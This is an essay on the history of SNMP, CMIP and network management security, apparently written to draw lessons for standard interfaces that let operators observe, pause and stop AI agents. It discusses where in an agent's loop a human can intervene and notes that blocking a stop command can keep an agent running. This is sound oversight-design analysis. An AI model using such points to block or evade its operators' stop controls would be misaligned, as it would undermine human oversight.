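# What the history of network management standards suggests about common control interfaces for AI agents

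## What a management interface is, for network devices and for AI agents

A management interface, or control interface, is the set of messages by which an outside party can inspect, change, pause or stop a device or a program. Such interfaces matter most to an operator who owns routers from one maker, switches from another and modems from a third. Each maker has its own commands and its own names for the same measurements, so the operator needs separate software, and often separate staff, for each. Since the late 1980s, buyers, vendors and standards bodies have tried to give all this equipment a common interface. Common methods for monitoring equipment spread widely, but common methods for changing it spread only under certain conditions.

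Companies that run AI agents now face a similar problem. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a database query or a payment system. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, lists banks and card companies that use AI agents for fraud detection, trading and risk assessment, and anticipates enterprises with "fleets" of them. A firm that buys one agent from its software supplier, buys another from a cloud provider and builds a third itself will probably want one log format, one way to hold a risky action for approval and one way to stop all three agents, but it can't count on getting them. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*, report that leading companies duplicate each other's work and that closed designs make it harder to connect systems.

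The word "agent" has two meanings here. In network management, it has long meant a small program inside a device that answers management requests. The full term is SNMP agent, after the Simple Network Management Protocol. An SNMP agent is only part of the managed device, while an AI agent is itself the thing somebody wants to manage.

### The parts of a management system

A management interface connects a manager, the program or operator that sends requests, to a managed system that answers them. Harrington, Presuhn and Wijnen (2002), in *An Architecture for Describing Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP) Management Frameworks*, describe a system with many devices that each contain an SNMP agent, at least one manager, and a protocol that carries information between them. A companion introduction from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) counts the management information itself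 as a fourth component, which is important but easy to overlook.

The protocol defines how a manager asks for a value and how the device replies. The data model is the agreed list of values a manager can read or change, with their names, types and meanings. For example, a protocol might let a manager request item 10 for the third network port, but only the data model specifies that item 10 is the number of bytes received. Two devices can follow the same protocol perfectly and still not work with the same management software, because their makers have named and arranged the values differently.

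Engineers took some time to agree even on this vocabulary. *On the Difference between Information Models and Data Models* (Pras and Schoenwaelder, 2003) reports a workshop held in Austin in December 2000, after long arguments in which people had used the same terms for different things. They responded by separating out a more abstract layer, the information model, which defines what objects exist and how they relate and leaves out all protocol detail. Several data models can implement one information model. By then the industry had at least four families of data model, each with its own language, and the IETF's own modules included numbering schemes and access rules specific to SNMP. Data models are separate from protocols in principle but partly depend on them in practice, so an industry that changes its protocol may have to rewrite its models too.

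The same problem is worse for AI agents. Du and colleagues give the example of an "emergency task", which may mean shutdown to an industrial robot and faster delivery to a logistics robot. A shared message format can ensure that the words arrive in the right fields, but not that both machines interpret them the same way. "Stop" could also mean stop immediately, stop after the current action, or stop and undo what has already been done.

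A management interface also includes notifications and access control. Notifications are messages that the managed system sends unprompted, for instance when a link fails, so that the manager need not keep checking. Access control decides which manager may read or change which items. Harrington and colleagues name two principal threats that security for SNMP should address: someone alters a message in transit, or someone poses as an authorised manager. They treat replayed messages and eavesdropping as secondary threats. They do not require protection against denial of service because, they argue, such an attack often looks just like the ordinary network failures that any management protocol has to survive. That seems reasonable for traffic statistics but is harder to accept for a command to stop an AI agent, since anyone who can block the command can keep the agent running.

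### Read access and write access

Read access is the ability to observe a system's state, and write access is the ability to change it. SNMP offered both from the start. Its specification, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Status of this Memo*, describes management information that may be "inspected or altered" by remote users. The risks are very different, because a faulty read puts a wrong number on a chart or exposes private information, while a faulty write can take down a network, including the connection the operator would need to repair it.

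This is why security problems limited writing more than reading. In 2002, Harrington and colleagues called the lack of secure write support the most important deficiency in the earlier versions of SNMP then still in use. Looking back in 2025, Du and colleagues associate SNMP with monitoring, and NETCONF and YANG with configuration.

*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides what a network exposes into observables, such as counters, alarms and logs, and actuators, such as configuration settings. It traces network automation from hand-written scripts through programmable controllers to systems built on large language models. Operators could see and automate more in each period, but this never settled when to trust a system to change the network. The paper proposes letting the language model suggest changes and leaving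 separate controllers, checks and authorisation steps to carry them out. It relies on a reading of representative systems rather than on failure rates, so its evidence for the historical pattern is stronger than its evidence that the proposed remedy works.

### In-band and out-of-band control

Management interfaces also differ in the route a command takes. With in-band control, the manager's message travels over the same network as ordinary traffic, and the device's own software receives and acts on it. This is cheap, and it works as long as the network and the software work. Out-of-band control uses a separate channel, such as a console port with its own phone line, a dedicated management network or, in many servers, a second small computer with its own network connection that can switch the main machine off and on.

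Management channels that depend less on the system they manage generally offer less precise control. A dedicated management port is no help when the operating system behind it has frozen. A remotely switched power socket will still work, but it can only turn the power off and on.

In-band management of an AI agent goes through its host, the software that runs it. The manager tells the host to pause, and the host does so if its developer wrote it properly. Sending the model a message that asks it to stop is weaker still, because stopping then depends on how the model responds. Out of band, an operator can revoke the agent's passwords and keys, cut its network access or shut down the machine it runs on. These measures don't need the host's cooperation, but they take no account of what the agent was in the middle of doing.

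### The AI agent loop

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent's model has no direct access to the payment system. It only produces output, which can include a request for the host to use a tool. The host makes the payment, passes the result back to the model and runs the model again to get the next step. The table shows one pass through this loop.

| Step | What happens | What an outside party could do |
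|---|---|---|
| Input | The host gathers the customer's message, the shop's standing instructions and a list of available tools | Read it, remove private data, refuse the task |
| Model call | The host sends all this to the model, which returns an answer or a request to use a tool | Log both sides, limit the number of calls, refuse further ones |
| Tool call | The host carries out the request, say a refund of $400 | Block it, change the amount, hold it until a person approves |
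| Result | The payment system replies, and the host adds the reply to the record | Check it for errors or planted instructions, withhold it from the model |
| Next turn | The host calls the model again, unless the model has given a final answer | Pause by keeping the record and waiting, or stop for good |

The most valuable moment to intervene is just before a tool call, when the host already has the model's choice of tool and inputs but nothing has happened yet. Once the call has gone out, an outside party can only observe and repair. Pausing between turns is fairly easy because the host holds the whole record and can resume from it, but pausing halfway through a payment may be impossible. Two specifications published in 2026 define fixed points of this kind, called hooks, where outside code can intervene.

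Almost everything in the right-hand column depends on the host. Even a well-specified check has no effect if the host skips it. A complete log of the loop shows the model's requests, but not necessarily the reasons for them.

It also matters who the outside party is. IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a personal view of what needs standardising, distinguishes communication between a person and an AI agent, between an AI agent and its tools, and between AI agents. It argues that there is little need for standards in the first case, though it raises the question of how to keep humans in the loop. In its example, a user booking a restaurant accepts an outdoor table, or aborts the booking on learning that the only free date is two weeks too late. That user is a customer in the middle of a conversation. Someone who supervises a thousand AI agents for an employer has a different job, which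 none of the three categories obviously covers.

### Who sets the standards

The IETF, founded in 1986, writes most of the Internet's protocols and publishes them in documents called RFCs. It has no members. According to the IETF, more than 7,000 people take part each year, all of them as individuals even when an employer pays for their time. Working groups decide by "rough consensus" instead of voting. One practical reason, according to Mark Nottingham, is that without a membership list nobody can say who would be entitled to vote. Anyone may post an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months and has no official standing, so a large number of drafts on a subject is evidence of interest and little else. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a proposed revision of the rules, allows an IETF group to develop a company's specification further only if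 the company hands over control of later changes.

Countries vote on standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) through their national bodies. A majority of a committee's participating bodies must accept a new project, and at least five of them must supply experts. The resulting draft passes if two-thirds of the participating bodies favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. ITU-T, the standards arm of the United Nations' telecommunications agency, admits both governments and companies. Under a procedure introduced in 2001, it approves a standard if a four-week call for comments brings only editorial corrections. ITU's *Standards approval* puts the average time under this procedure at two months. ITU-T keeps a slower procedure for subjects with regulatory implications. Until the mid-1990s, approval took about four years on average, including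 when rival management protocols first competed.

Industry consortia are groups of companies with an interest in the same market, and each sets its own rules on dues and voting. Pras and Schoenwaelder mention several that produced management models, including the Distributed Management Task Force and the TeleManagement Forum.

Open-source foundations look after shared code as well as documents. The Linux Foundation formed the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and Nalley, who chairs its board, counted 146 members by the following February. Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists eight Platinum members, which pay $350,000 each, or $370,000 if they are new to the Linux Foundation. Each has a guaranteed seat on the governing board and names one person to the committee that reviews new projects. Gold members pay at least $200,000 and may stand for a shared board seat. Universities, non-profits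 and government bodies can join free, without a vote. The working groups, including one on observability and traceability, are open to all members. Companies can buy influence more openly here than at the IETF, where a large company can still gain influence by paying many people to attend.

Government agencies can convene, advise, pay or compel. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) does the first two. The US standards agency holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards.

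### What counts as success

Publication is a poor test of a standard because, under IETF rules, a specification can usually become a Proposed Standard, the first formal grade, before anyone has built it. The higher grade, Internet Standard, requires at least two independent implementations that work with each other, widespread deployment and a good record in operation. *Standards Track Maturity Levels* (Housley, 2011) set out the rule now in force, and Salz and Bradner keep these central requirements.

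Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, define success as meeting the original goals and being widely deployed. A protocol can fail because mainstream products don't support it, because nobody installs those products or switches the feature on, or because it is available but nobody has a use for it. They conclude from their case studies that good technical design has little effect on early success. Filling a real need and benefiting early adopters before everyone else joins matter far more, and adoption is easiest when the people who must do the work also gain from it. None of their eight case studies is of a management protocol, so the findings are only suggestive here. Still, they suggest that common control interfaces may be hard to get adopted, because the vendor does much of the work while the buyer gets much of the benefit, including the freedom to switch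 vendors later.

A management standard succeeds when independent products from several vendors support it, in real use, for a stated function. "Independent" means that different people wrote the software. If four vendors ship the same free library, its popularity doesn't show whether a fifth vendor could build a compatible product from the written standard alone. Real use excludes demonstrations and features that customers leave switched off. The function must be stated because a standard can succeed for monitoring and fail for control, as when a router reports its traffic through a standard protocol but rejects every attempt to change a setting.

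Thaler and Aboba suggest waiting five to ten years before calling an average protocol a failure. By that standard, it would be too early to call the AI agent control specifications of 2026 failures before 2031.

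## Two rival protocols, 1987 to 1992: SNMP and CMIP

At the start of 1987 the Internet had no standard protocol for managing equipment from several vendors, and by the end of that year it had three proposals. Much of the pressure for a standard came from NSFNET, a fast-growing university network funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Craig Partridge, an engineer who had worked on network management at the research firm BBN, recalls that Steve Wolff of the NSF asked him for a solution (mailing-list message quoted in full in Day, 2019, *inter-network communication history*). Partridge produced the High-Level Entity Management System (HEMS). A HEMS manager sent a device a single query describing all the data it needed, and the device processed the query and returned the result. The manager could also query which data the device was able to report.

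Jeff Case, Marty Schoffstall and others thought HEMS was too complex to deploy as fast as NSFNET needed. They wrote a much smaller protocol for routers, then usually called gateways, and named it the Simple Gateway Monitoring Protocol (SGMP). *Simple Gateway Monitoring* (Davin, Case and colleagues, 1987) aimed to have the gateway itself do as little management work as possible. It also warned that long-term use of its mechanisms "should be seriously questioned" once something more comprehensive became available. Two regional networks, NYSERNet and SURAnet, were soon using SGMP.

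The third proposal was the Common Management Information Protocol (CMIP), from ISO. It belonged to Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of network protocols that many governments and vendors expected to replace TCP/IP, the family the Internet runs on. *GOSIP & compliance* (Day, 2022) traces CMIP's design to IEEE 802, the committee that standardises local networks. In 1984 and 1985 its members built a protocol much like SNMP, found that it generated a lot of traffic to accomplish little, and switched to a richer model based on objects. By Day's account, IBM had been stalling management work in ISO to protect its own network architecture, and only IEEE's proposals got that work moving. Vendors then adapted CMIP to run over TCP/IP, a combination known as CMOT.

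### The decision of 1988

The Internet Activities Board (IAB), which set technical policy for the Internet, asked a committee to choose among HEMS, SGMP and CMIP. *IAB Recommendations for the Development of Internet Network Management Standards* (Cerf, 1988) reports on the committee's single meeting, on 29 February 1988. HEMS had the most thorough list of things to monitor, an experimental implementation and serious interest from Cisco. SGMP could handle only integers and strings of bytes, but it was running on real networks. The router maker Proteon supported it, as did IBM, MCI and Merit, which were building NSFNET. CMIP was the broadest of the three, but it had "almost no implementation as yet" and had failed its first ISO ballot. Vendors backed it because they expected the OSI protocols to spread and thought they would have to support them.

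As the day ended, Partridge offered to withdraw HEMS if that would produce an Internet-wide agreement. The committee then recommended SGMP, now renamed SNMP, for the short term because "the software is available and in operation", and CMIP for the long term. Members expected ISO's initiatives and US government purchasing guidelines to eventually force federal agencies, and hence their suppliers, to adopt OSI protocols. They also thought ISO would take the Internet community more seriously if the community's advice came from running CMIP on a large network. The IAB endorsed the plan on 21 March.

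The committee wanted the IETF to take charge of SNMP to "eliminate vendor-specific bias or control over the SNMP and its evolution". It was probably most worried about Proteon, which supported SGMP and employed Chuck Davin, one of SGMP's four authors. The IAB gave the IETF 90 days to publish any revisions and told it to be "extremely sensitive" to the need to keep SNMP simple.

Both protocols were to share one data model, the Management Information Base (MIB), to make the later move to CMIP easier. A device could then change protocols and keep the same variables. The plan is attractive to any industry that can't yet agree on a protocol, since people can start defining the variables in the meantime.

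The committee's members agreed that they had no common understanding of what managing the Internet involved and that they would learn by doing it. That favoured SNMP, the only candidate in regular use.

### How SNMP works

SNMP presents a device as a collection of numbered variables, and a manager performs every task by reading or setting them. Case, Fedor and colleagues (1990), in *A Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP)*, give two reasons for this design. The SNMP agent needs only two basic functions, and the protocol does not have to define commands, which keep growing in number and can have arbitrarily complex meanings. To reboot a device, for example, a manager could set a variable that holds the number of seconds until the next restart.

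Each variable has a name made of integers, which trace a path through a worldwide tree. The path 1.3.6.1.2.1 leads to the standard Internet variables, and 1.3.6.1.2.1.1.1.0 is a description of the device. The final 0 means there is only one such variable. When a device has several of something, such as network ports, the last number identifies which one.

With a *get* message, the manager names one or more variables and the device replies with their values. A *get-next* message asks for whichever variable comes next in numerical order, so a manager can read a table without knowing how many rows it has. Case and colleagues give the example of a three-row routing table, which takes four requests to read. The first three requests each return one row, and the fourth returns variables from outside the table, which shows that the table has ended.

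A *set* message assigns new values. If it names several variables, the device should change them all as if at the same moment, and if one can't take its new value, the device returns an error. The device can also send a *trap*, SNMP's term for a notification, to report an event such as a restart. SNMP's designers kept traps few and expected managers to get most of their information by querying devices regularly, using traps to decide where to look.

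Each SNMP message travels in a single packet over UDP, a basic delivery service that doesn't check whether packets arrive. Devices don't have to accept messages longer than 484 bytes. These choices keep the SNMP agent small, but they make it awkward to collect a lot of data at once.

### How CMIP works

CMIP presents a device as a set of objects. *The Common Management Information Services and Protocol over TCP/IP (CMOT)* (Warrier and Besaw, 1989) explains that each object belongs to a class and has attributes. For example, a port is an object, and its error counter is one of its attributes. Objects also contain other objects, as when a device contains a table of ports and the table contains each port.

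In CMIP, the manager and the device first open an association, a session in which they agree on which operations they will support. The manager can then get or set attributes, create or delete objects, and tell an object to perform an action such as a self-test. The device can report events and, unlike with an SNMP trap, request confirmation that the manager received the report.

CMIP's main advantage is that one request can cover many objects. The manager chooses a scope: a single object, everything a given number of levels below it, or everything beneath it. A filter then keeps only the objects that meet a condition, such as routes with an age over 100. If the request changes something, the manager also chooses between "best effort", where the device changes whatever it can, and "atomic", where it changes every selected object or none.

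CMOT devices could not always offer all this. The shared Internet data model had no way of defining actions or events, so CMIP's action command had no standard actions to invoke. Warrier and Besaw also let a device conform at any of five levels, so one conforming device might accept changes while another did not. The lowest level required only sending event reports, only the top two required filtering, and only the highest required actions. Every SNMP implementation, by contrast, had to support all five message types.

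### One port in both protocols

Suppose an operator suspects a bad cable on port 3 of a router and wants to read the port's error counter, then disable the port. Both protocols can use the same table of ports. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *The Interfaces Group* reproduces a later version of the table's definition, which was mandatory for all systems. Item 14 of the table counts incoming packets with errors. Item 7 is the state the operator wants for the port, where 1 means up and 2 means down, and item 8 is its actual state.

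| Step | SNMP | CMIP over TCP/IP |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | Nothing to do | Open an association and agree on operations |
| Read errors | Get 1.3.6.1.2.1.2.2.1.14.3 | Get attribute 14 of the port object whose index is 3 |
| Reply | The variable's name and value, say 5,210 | The object's class and identity, the time, and the value 5,210 |
| Disable the port | Set 1.3.6.1.2.1.2.2.1.7.3 to 2 | Set attribute 7 of the same object to 2 |
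| Check the result | Get 1.3.6.1.2.1.2.2.1.8.3 | Get attribute 8 of the same object |
| Disconnect | Nothing to do | Release the association |

In practice the manager would read the counter at least twice, because it is a running total and a large number might be left over from last month. SNMP takes fewer steps for this job, and CMIP offers the operator very little extra benefit.

The comparison changes if the operator wants to disable every port with more than 1,000 errors on a device with 48 ports. An SNMP manager doing a simple walk through the table sends 49 get-next requests, receives 49 replies, compares the numbers itself and sends set messages for the bad ports. With CMIP, the manager can send one set request to the table of ports, with a scope of one level and a filter for error counts above 1,000. The device does the comparison and sends a reply for each port it has changed. This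 saves a lot of traffic, but one badly written filter could disable every port at once, including the one the operator is connected through.

### The review of 1989

A second committee met on 12 June 1989 to review the plan's progress. *Report of the Second Ad Hoc Network Management Review Group* (Cerf, 1989) describes rapid progress for SNMP. Cisco, Proteon and the Wollongong Group had implementations in the field. NYSERNet and a team in Tennessee had written reference versions, and MIT and Carnegie Mellon University had versions anyone could use for free. Networks within the Internet and private networks in several countries were running SNMP. The committee learned of no publicly available implementation of CMOT, although several vendors were reportedly planning one.

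The two working groups had agreed on a common MIB of roughly 100 variables. But a typical SNMP monitoring system supported another 100 to 200 that vendors or experimenters had defined, many of them specific to one device or protocol. A manager limited to the common MIB would therefore have missed half to two-thirds of the variables on such a system.

The shared data model had also become an obstacle. To add to it, the two groups had to agree on an extended set of rules for defining variables, and they had not done so. SNMP's users wanted variables for new devices and protocols as soon as possible. CMOT's designers needed object classes and a separate containment hierarchy, which the simpler Internet rules lacked. Cerf's committee concluded that tying both protocols to one model, which in theory would make it easier to move between them, had "stifled exploration" on working networks.

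The committee recommended relaxing the link for 12 months. Each group could define its own variables, putting those that only one protocol could support in experimental or private parts of the tree. The first common MIB would stay unchanged. The IAB adopted the plan in July. The following year, Case and colleagues wrote that the needs of the two frameworks were more different than expected.

This helped SNMP much more than CMOT, because SNMP already had users who wanted new variables and vendors ready to supply them. It also made the planned migration less likely, since anyone moving to CMIP later would have to translate each new SNMP variable. By May 1990 SNMP was a full Internet standard and CMOT was still a draft. *The Common Management Information Services and Protocols for the Internet* (Warrier, Besaw and colleagues, 1990) revised CMOT that October to match ISO's finished standard,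 but by then SNMP had a large lead.

Some participants think the loose approach to data models did lasting harm. Day (2019), in another message to *inter-network communication history*, argues that SNMP went wrong because its designers saw too late that the models of different technologies needed to resemble each other. Day worked on a Motorola product, fielded in 1986, that used one common structure for several kinds of local network and other protocols. Day says it could partly manage devices it had never encountered. Under SNMP's looser approach, every management program had to handle each vendor's variables separately. The 1989 decision probably helped SNMP spread but made it less useful once it had, so both views can be right.

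### Why SNMP won

Early demonstrations explain less of SNMP's success than one might expect, because Interop 88, a trade show for TCP/IP vendors in the autumn of 1988, featured both SNMP tools and CMOT prototypes. Warrier and Besaw took the prototypes as ample proof of "widespread vendor support". SNMP went into products within months, while the CMOT prototypes had led to nothing public by June 1989.

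Urgent need is a better explanation. Cerf's 1988 report describes an Internet that "desperately needs tools" to cope with its growth. In a message that Cerf (2022) answers in *GOSIP & compliance*, Partridge recalls daily congestion collapses between 1987 and 1990 and says SNMP "promptly made a *huge* difference". Operators in that position could not wait for CMIP, which only became an International Standard around 1990. In the same discussion, Crocker (2022) jokes that the OSI suite as a whole was always going to be ready in a couple of years.

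The availability of code also helps explain why SNMP was ready and CMIP was not. In the thread that Day quotes, Jack Haverty, who had helped run the Internet's early gateways at BBN, writes that there was no ISO code to play with and that the stacks of documents put him to sleep. Auerbach (2022), also in *GOSIP & compliance*, complains that even getting the OSI documents was expensive. An engineer curious about SNMP could download its specification and a working implementation for free.

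Simplicity is the usual explanation for SNMP's success, and the hardest to assess. Sabo (1992), in *Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP)*, a report for buyers of network equipment, says that SNMP's simplicity made it cheap for vendors to support and that it needed far less memory and processing than CMIP. Schow, who built management systems at the time, agrees in *inter-network communication history* (2019). Both protocols described their data in a notation called ASN.1, but SNMP used only a limited part of it, while CMIP needed all of it. According to Partridge, managed devices often ran on 68000 processors, with only a few hundred kilobytes of memory to spare for management.

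Day disputes this. Randy Presuhn, another participant, told Day that the CMIP implementation was smaller than SNMP's, and other sources told Day that SNMP's was the largest of the three. Day thinks that keeping variables in numerical order may take more code than handling objects. Partridge partly agrees. He vaguely remembers that the first SNMP implementations were large because of the ASN.1 software they used. He guesses that HEMS and SNMP would have needed about the same amount of code on most devices, but that SNMP would have needed less on the very simplest devices and more on the manager's side.

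No one in this exchange gives measurements for the competing programs, though Auerbach puts the core of one commercial SNMP implementation at about 12 kilobytes, so SNMP could be small. CMIP's own code may have been compact too, but it was designed to run on several other OSI layers, which may have made the whole package large. Warrier and Besaw themselves described those layers as needing a lot of memory and processing time, and they replaced them with a slimmed-down substitute for CMOT.

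The dissenters have a stronger case on capability. Day says that important jobs which took hundreds of SNMP requests and replies would have taken two with HEMS or CMIP, and that a management system shouldn't flood a network already in trouble. Auerbach, who had sold SNMP software and so had no obvious reason to favor CMIP, still calls its selection and filtering "really good ideas". Around 2010 Auerbach rebuilt SNMP with some of that filtering, and the new code was roughly as small as the old core and ran far faster. But the rebuild also changed the data format and the transport, and ran on much newer hardware, so it is better evidence that filtering can be compact than that 1988 devices could have handled it.

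Partridge adds that many of CMIP's features appeared first in HEMS or SNMP, while CMIP's specification was still empty. Crocker (2022) agrees in a later *GOSIP & compliance* message. If they are right, CMIP was not yet a finished, more advanced alternative to SNMP in 1988.

SNMP was also less simple than its name suggests, partly because of its rivalry with CMIP. Crocker recalls that OSI's supporters pressed for ASN.1 in the hope that data would work with whichever protocol won. In an earlier message, Crocker (2019), in *inter-network communication history*, says this made SNMP substantially more complex to use and that the politics caused quite a bit of delay. Carpenter (2019), in the same thread, says Marshall Rose, who chaired the SNMP working group, later regretted the "S" for "Simple". Purvy (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, describes sitting on a committee at the equipment maker 3Com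 that spent a lot of time debating CMOT against SNMP and, as far as Purvy recalls, accomplished little.

Purchasing checklists became a factor later. Schow describes SNMP as an item that any manufacturer had to tick on a customer's request for proposals to sell its equipment. That would have made support nearly universal, but buyers can only put a protocol on a checklist once there are products to choose from. Sabo dates the surge of interest beyond the Internet to 1989, after the first implementations had shipped.

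The evidence suggests that SNMP won mainly because it was already running when operators needed it, which its small scope made possible. Free code and the IAB's endorsement then helped it spread, and checklists made it hard for vendors to leave out. This fits Thaler and Aboba's finding that meeting a real need matters more to early success than technical quality. Working code did not guarantee success, however. HEMS had it too, along with a well-regarded design and a major vendor's interest, but disappeared because its designer gave it up to get an agreement.

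Most of this success was in monitoring. SNMP had weak security, and many vendors left its set operation out or switched it off.

### Why government purchasing rules did not save CMIP

The 1988 plan relied heavily on the US government as a customer. The Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP) set out which OSI protocols federal agencies should buy, and the IAB's committee assumed suppliers would have to follow. This was reasonable because the government was a very large buyer, and a vendor that had built CMIP for federal customers might well have sold it to everyone else.

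Sabo reports that NIST did not propose the first version of a Government Network Management Profile until 31 May 1991. The profile required CMIP, left out SNMP, and was to be mandatory for federal agencies. By that July, more than 250 organisations and other applicants had obtained numbers under which to define private SNMP variables. Sabo was already writing of the "costly retooling of entrenched network systems" that would follow if the rules were extended to government contractors and universities, but thought such an extension unlikely.

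The profile was also weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests. The profile and some of the standards it adopted were still in development, and agencies with networks to run could hardly wait for products that met them. In the meantime, the profile was meant to guide agencies in choosing among existing tools. Its first phase concentrated on the two lowest network layers because a 1990 survey had found that agencies were mainly concerned with local networks and the bridges between them.

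Buying OSI networks also did not necessarily mean buying CMIP. In June 1990 the IETF published a way of running SNMP over OSI protocols, so even an agency that moved its whole network to OSI could in principle have kept SNMP. The government was only one customer, and Sabo notes that European vendors, businesses and academics were also taking up SNMP, although they had had little say in its design.

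A purchasing rule can create demand for a standard, but it works best when suppliers already sell products that use it. This rule named CMIP, which few products supported, and omitted SNMP, even though agencies could buy SNMP products.

### Why CMIP lasted longer in telephone networks

Telephone carriers chose CMIP instead. In the late 1980s the standards arm of the ITU began work on the Telecommunications Management Network (TMN), a common framework for managing switches, transmission lines and other carrier equipment. TMN used CMIP for its main interface between this equipment and the carriers' management systems, and the ITU also published CMIP as a standard. Carriers kept using CMIP long after most companies with TCP/IP networks had stopped considering it.

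CMIP was a better technical fit for telephone carriers. A carrier doesn't want to lose an alarm from an exchange that serves thousands of customers, and CMIP could confirm that an event report had arrived, whereas an SNMP trap could be lost without anyone noticing. CMIP also had commands for creating and deleting objects, which suited the work of creating and later removing a circuit's connections across several pieces of equipment. The extra memory it needed added little to the price of a large, expensive telephone exchange, though it could be a serious cost in a small router or modem.

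Carriers also bought equipment differently from Internet operators. They had taken part in ITU standards for decades, planned purchases years ahead and bought from a fairly small number of large suppliers. They could write CMIP into their contracts and wait for delivery, which operators of the struggling Internet of 1988 could not do. The equipment and the management systems built for it then stayed in service for many years. A carrier could also keep using CMIP whatever the rest of the industry did, because it mostly needed the protocol to connect its own management systems to its own equipment.

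## Why SNMP was used to watch equipment and seldom to change it, 1990 to 2002

SNMP became the most widely used standard tool for managing networks, and according to the networking textbook author Stallings, virtually all vendors of network equipment provided it. Operators used it to draw traffic graphs and raise alarms, but most of them made changes by typing commands or running scripts. SNMP's set message could in principle have made those changes, but most operators did not use it for this, partly because it was insecure for most of the 1990s.

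### A password in plain text

The first version of SNMP protected a device with a community string, a shared password sent as text in every message. The device compared it with the strings its owner had configured to decide whether the sender could read, write or do neither. SNMP sent the string unencrypted, so anyone who could watch the traffic could copy it. A device could also refuse requests from unknown addresses, but an attacker could easily put a false return address on a UDP packet, and could disable a port without seeing the reply.

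Attackers could often get in without eavesdropping, by trying default community strings. MacFaden, Partain and colleagues (2003), in *Configuring Networks and Devices with Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP)*, a guide from an IETF working group, told vendors not to ship devices with the strings "public" and "private", because attackers had already exploited such defaults. Nearly all the examples in Cisco's instructions for changing settings on its switches use "public" for reading and "private" for writing.

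SNMP's designers knew its authentication was weak. *Introduction and Applicability Statements for Internet-Standard Management Framework* (Case, Mundy and colleagues, 2002) calls the scheme "trivial" and a known fundamental weakness. The designers had expected a fight over anything stronger, since security meant different things to different people and some users didn't need it. They left a place in the design for better authentication and put off the details. This probably helped SNMP ship quickly, but the delay hurt its use for changing equipment far more than its use for monitoring, since anyone who stole the write password could reconfigure the network.

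### Parties, and the split over SNMPv2

Galvin, McCloghrie and Davin (1992) published the first secure design that July in *SNMP Security Protocols*. It replaced the community with the "party". An early issue of The Simple Times, a newsletter about SNMP, describes a party as the identity of one program at one network location in one security context. The same program could act as several parties, such as one with neither authentication nor encryption and another with both. The device could then identify exactly who had sent a message and which protections applied to it. But every device had to keep a database of parties, and each message became "a wrapper inside a wrapper inside a wrapper".

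SNMPv2 came out in April 1993 with a party-based design, which Galvin and McCloghrie (1993) set out in *Security Protocols for version 2 of the Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMPv2)*. It also added larger counters, a message for fetching tables in bulk, notifications that the receiver confirms, and better ways to create and delete table rows. According to IETF (1994) minutes from December of that year, Cisco had been shipping SNMPv2 with all the party variables since October, on all current products that ran its main operating system.

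The Simple Times (1997) recounts that the working group then changed its mind, deciding that a design based on users was much simpler and that operators were more likely to understand and deploy it. Each user has a name and secret keys, much as with an ordinary login. But the group couldn't agree on what else to include. Supporters of one version, SNMPv2u, wanted to standardise security early with a minimal specification, so that vendors could quickly put it into simple devices. Supporters of the other, SNMPv2* (pronounced "star"), wanted to settle at the same time how an operator would set up security remotely on a large network, in case the security design didn't work at that scale.

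Both positions were reasonable, but the dispute stopped progress. *Computerworld* reported in 1996 that the group had stalled in September 1995 and split the next month. In its article *SNMP anything but simple for Internet task force*, Bert Wijnen, an IBM programmer on the SNMPv2u side, expected many companies to wait for a merged version. In January 1996 the IETF published the agreed parts of SNMPv2, which became SNMPv2c when combined with the old community strings. Case and colleagues wrote that SNMPv2c had the most support within the IETF despite having no security, and that neither of its two secure rivals had enough support.

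An advisory team spent the second half of 1996 looking for a compromise. It couldn't just take pieces from each version, because one side would agree to give something up and then discover that the change damaged something else it cared about. So the team divided the design into modules that the IETF could finish separately. A new working group began in March 1997, with instructions to work quickly and not to insist on perfection. It produced SNMPv3, which added authentication, encryption and rules about which users may read or change which variables.

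| Date | Event | Protection for a set request |
|---|---|---|
| May 1990 | SNMP becomes a full Internet standard | Plain-text community string |
| July 1992 | The first secure design appears | Parties, on paper |
| April 1993 | SNMPv2 adopts parties | Parties, in some products from 1994 |
| January 1996 | The IETF publishes SNMPv2 without its own security | Community string again |
| December 1997 | SNMPv3 passes its final review as a Proposed Standard | Users with keys |
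| December 2002 | SNMPv3 becomes a full Internet standard | Users with keys |

Operators therefore waited more than seven and a half years after SNMP became a full standard for a secure version that the IETF would stand by, and another five for that version, SNMPv3, to become a full standard itself. Customers who bought products with the party design between 1994 and 1996 had invested in a design the IETF soon abandoned. SNMPv3 took even longer to reach actual networks, and *Overview of the 2002 IAB Network Management Workshop* (Schoenwaelder, 2003) describes it as only beginning to gain significant deployment. Operators also found its keys complicated to manage because the keys didn't fit in with their existing password and key systems.

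### The flaws disclosed in February 2002

On 12 February 2002, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security flaws, warned that SNMP products from a "very wide variety of vendors" might be vulnerable. A research group at Oulu University in Finland had tested popular products by sending them malformed SNMP messages. CERT/CC's *Multiple vulnerabilities in SNMPv1 request handling* (2002) reports that some products crashed or became unstable, and that some of the flaws could let an attacker take control of a device. An attacker could exploit some of the flaws without the right community string.

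Products varied a lot in how they handled the tests. The storage-network company CNT found that three of the tests made one of its routers hang or abort, and someone had to restart it, while another of its products passed every test. The software firm Aprisma found problems with fewer than ten messages out of thousands. The equipment maker ADTRAN listed disabling SNMP among the precautions customers could take while it finished testing. That was hard for operators to do because there were few practical alternatives to SNMP, as CERT/CC (2002) admitted the next day.

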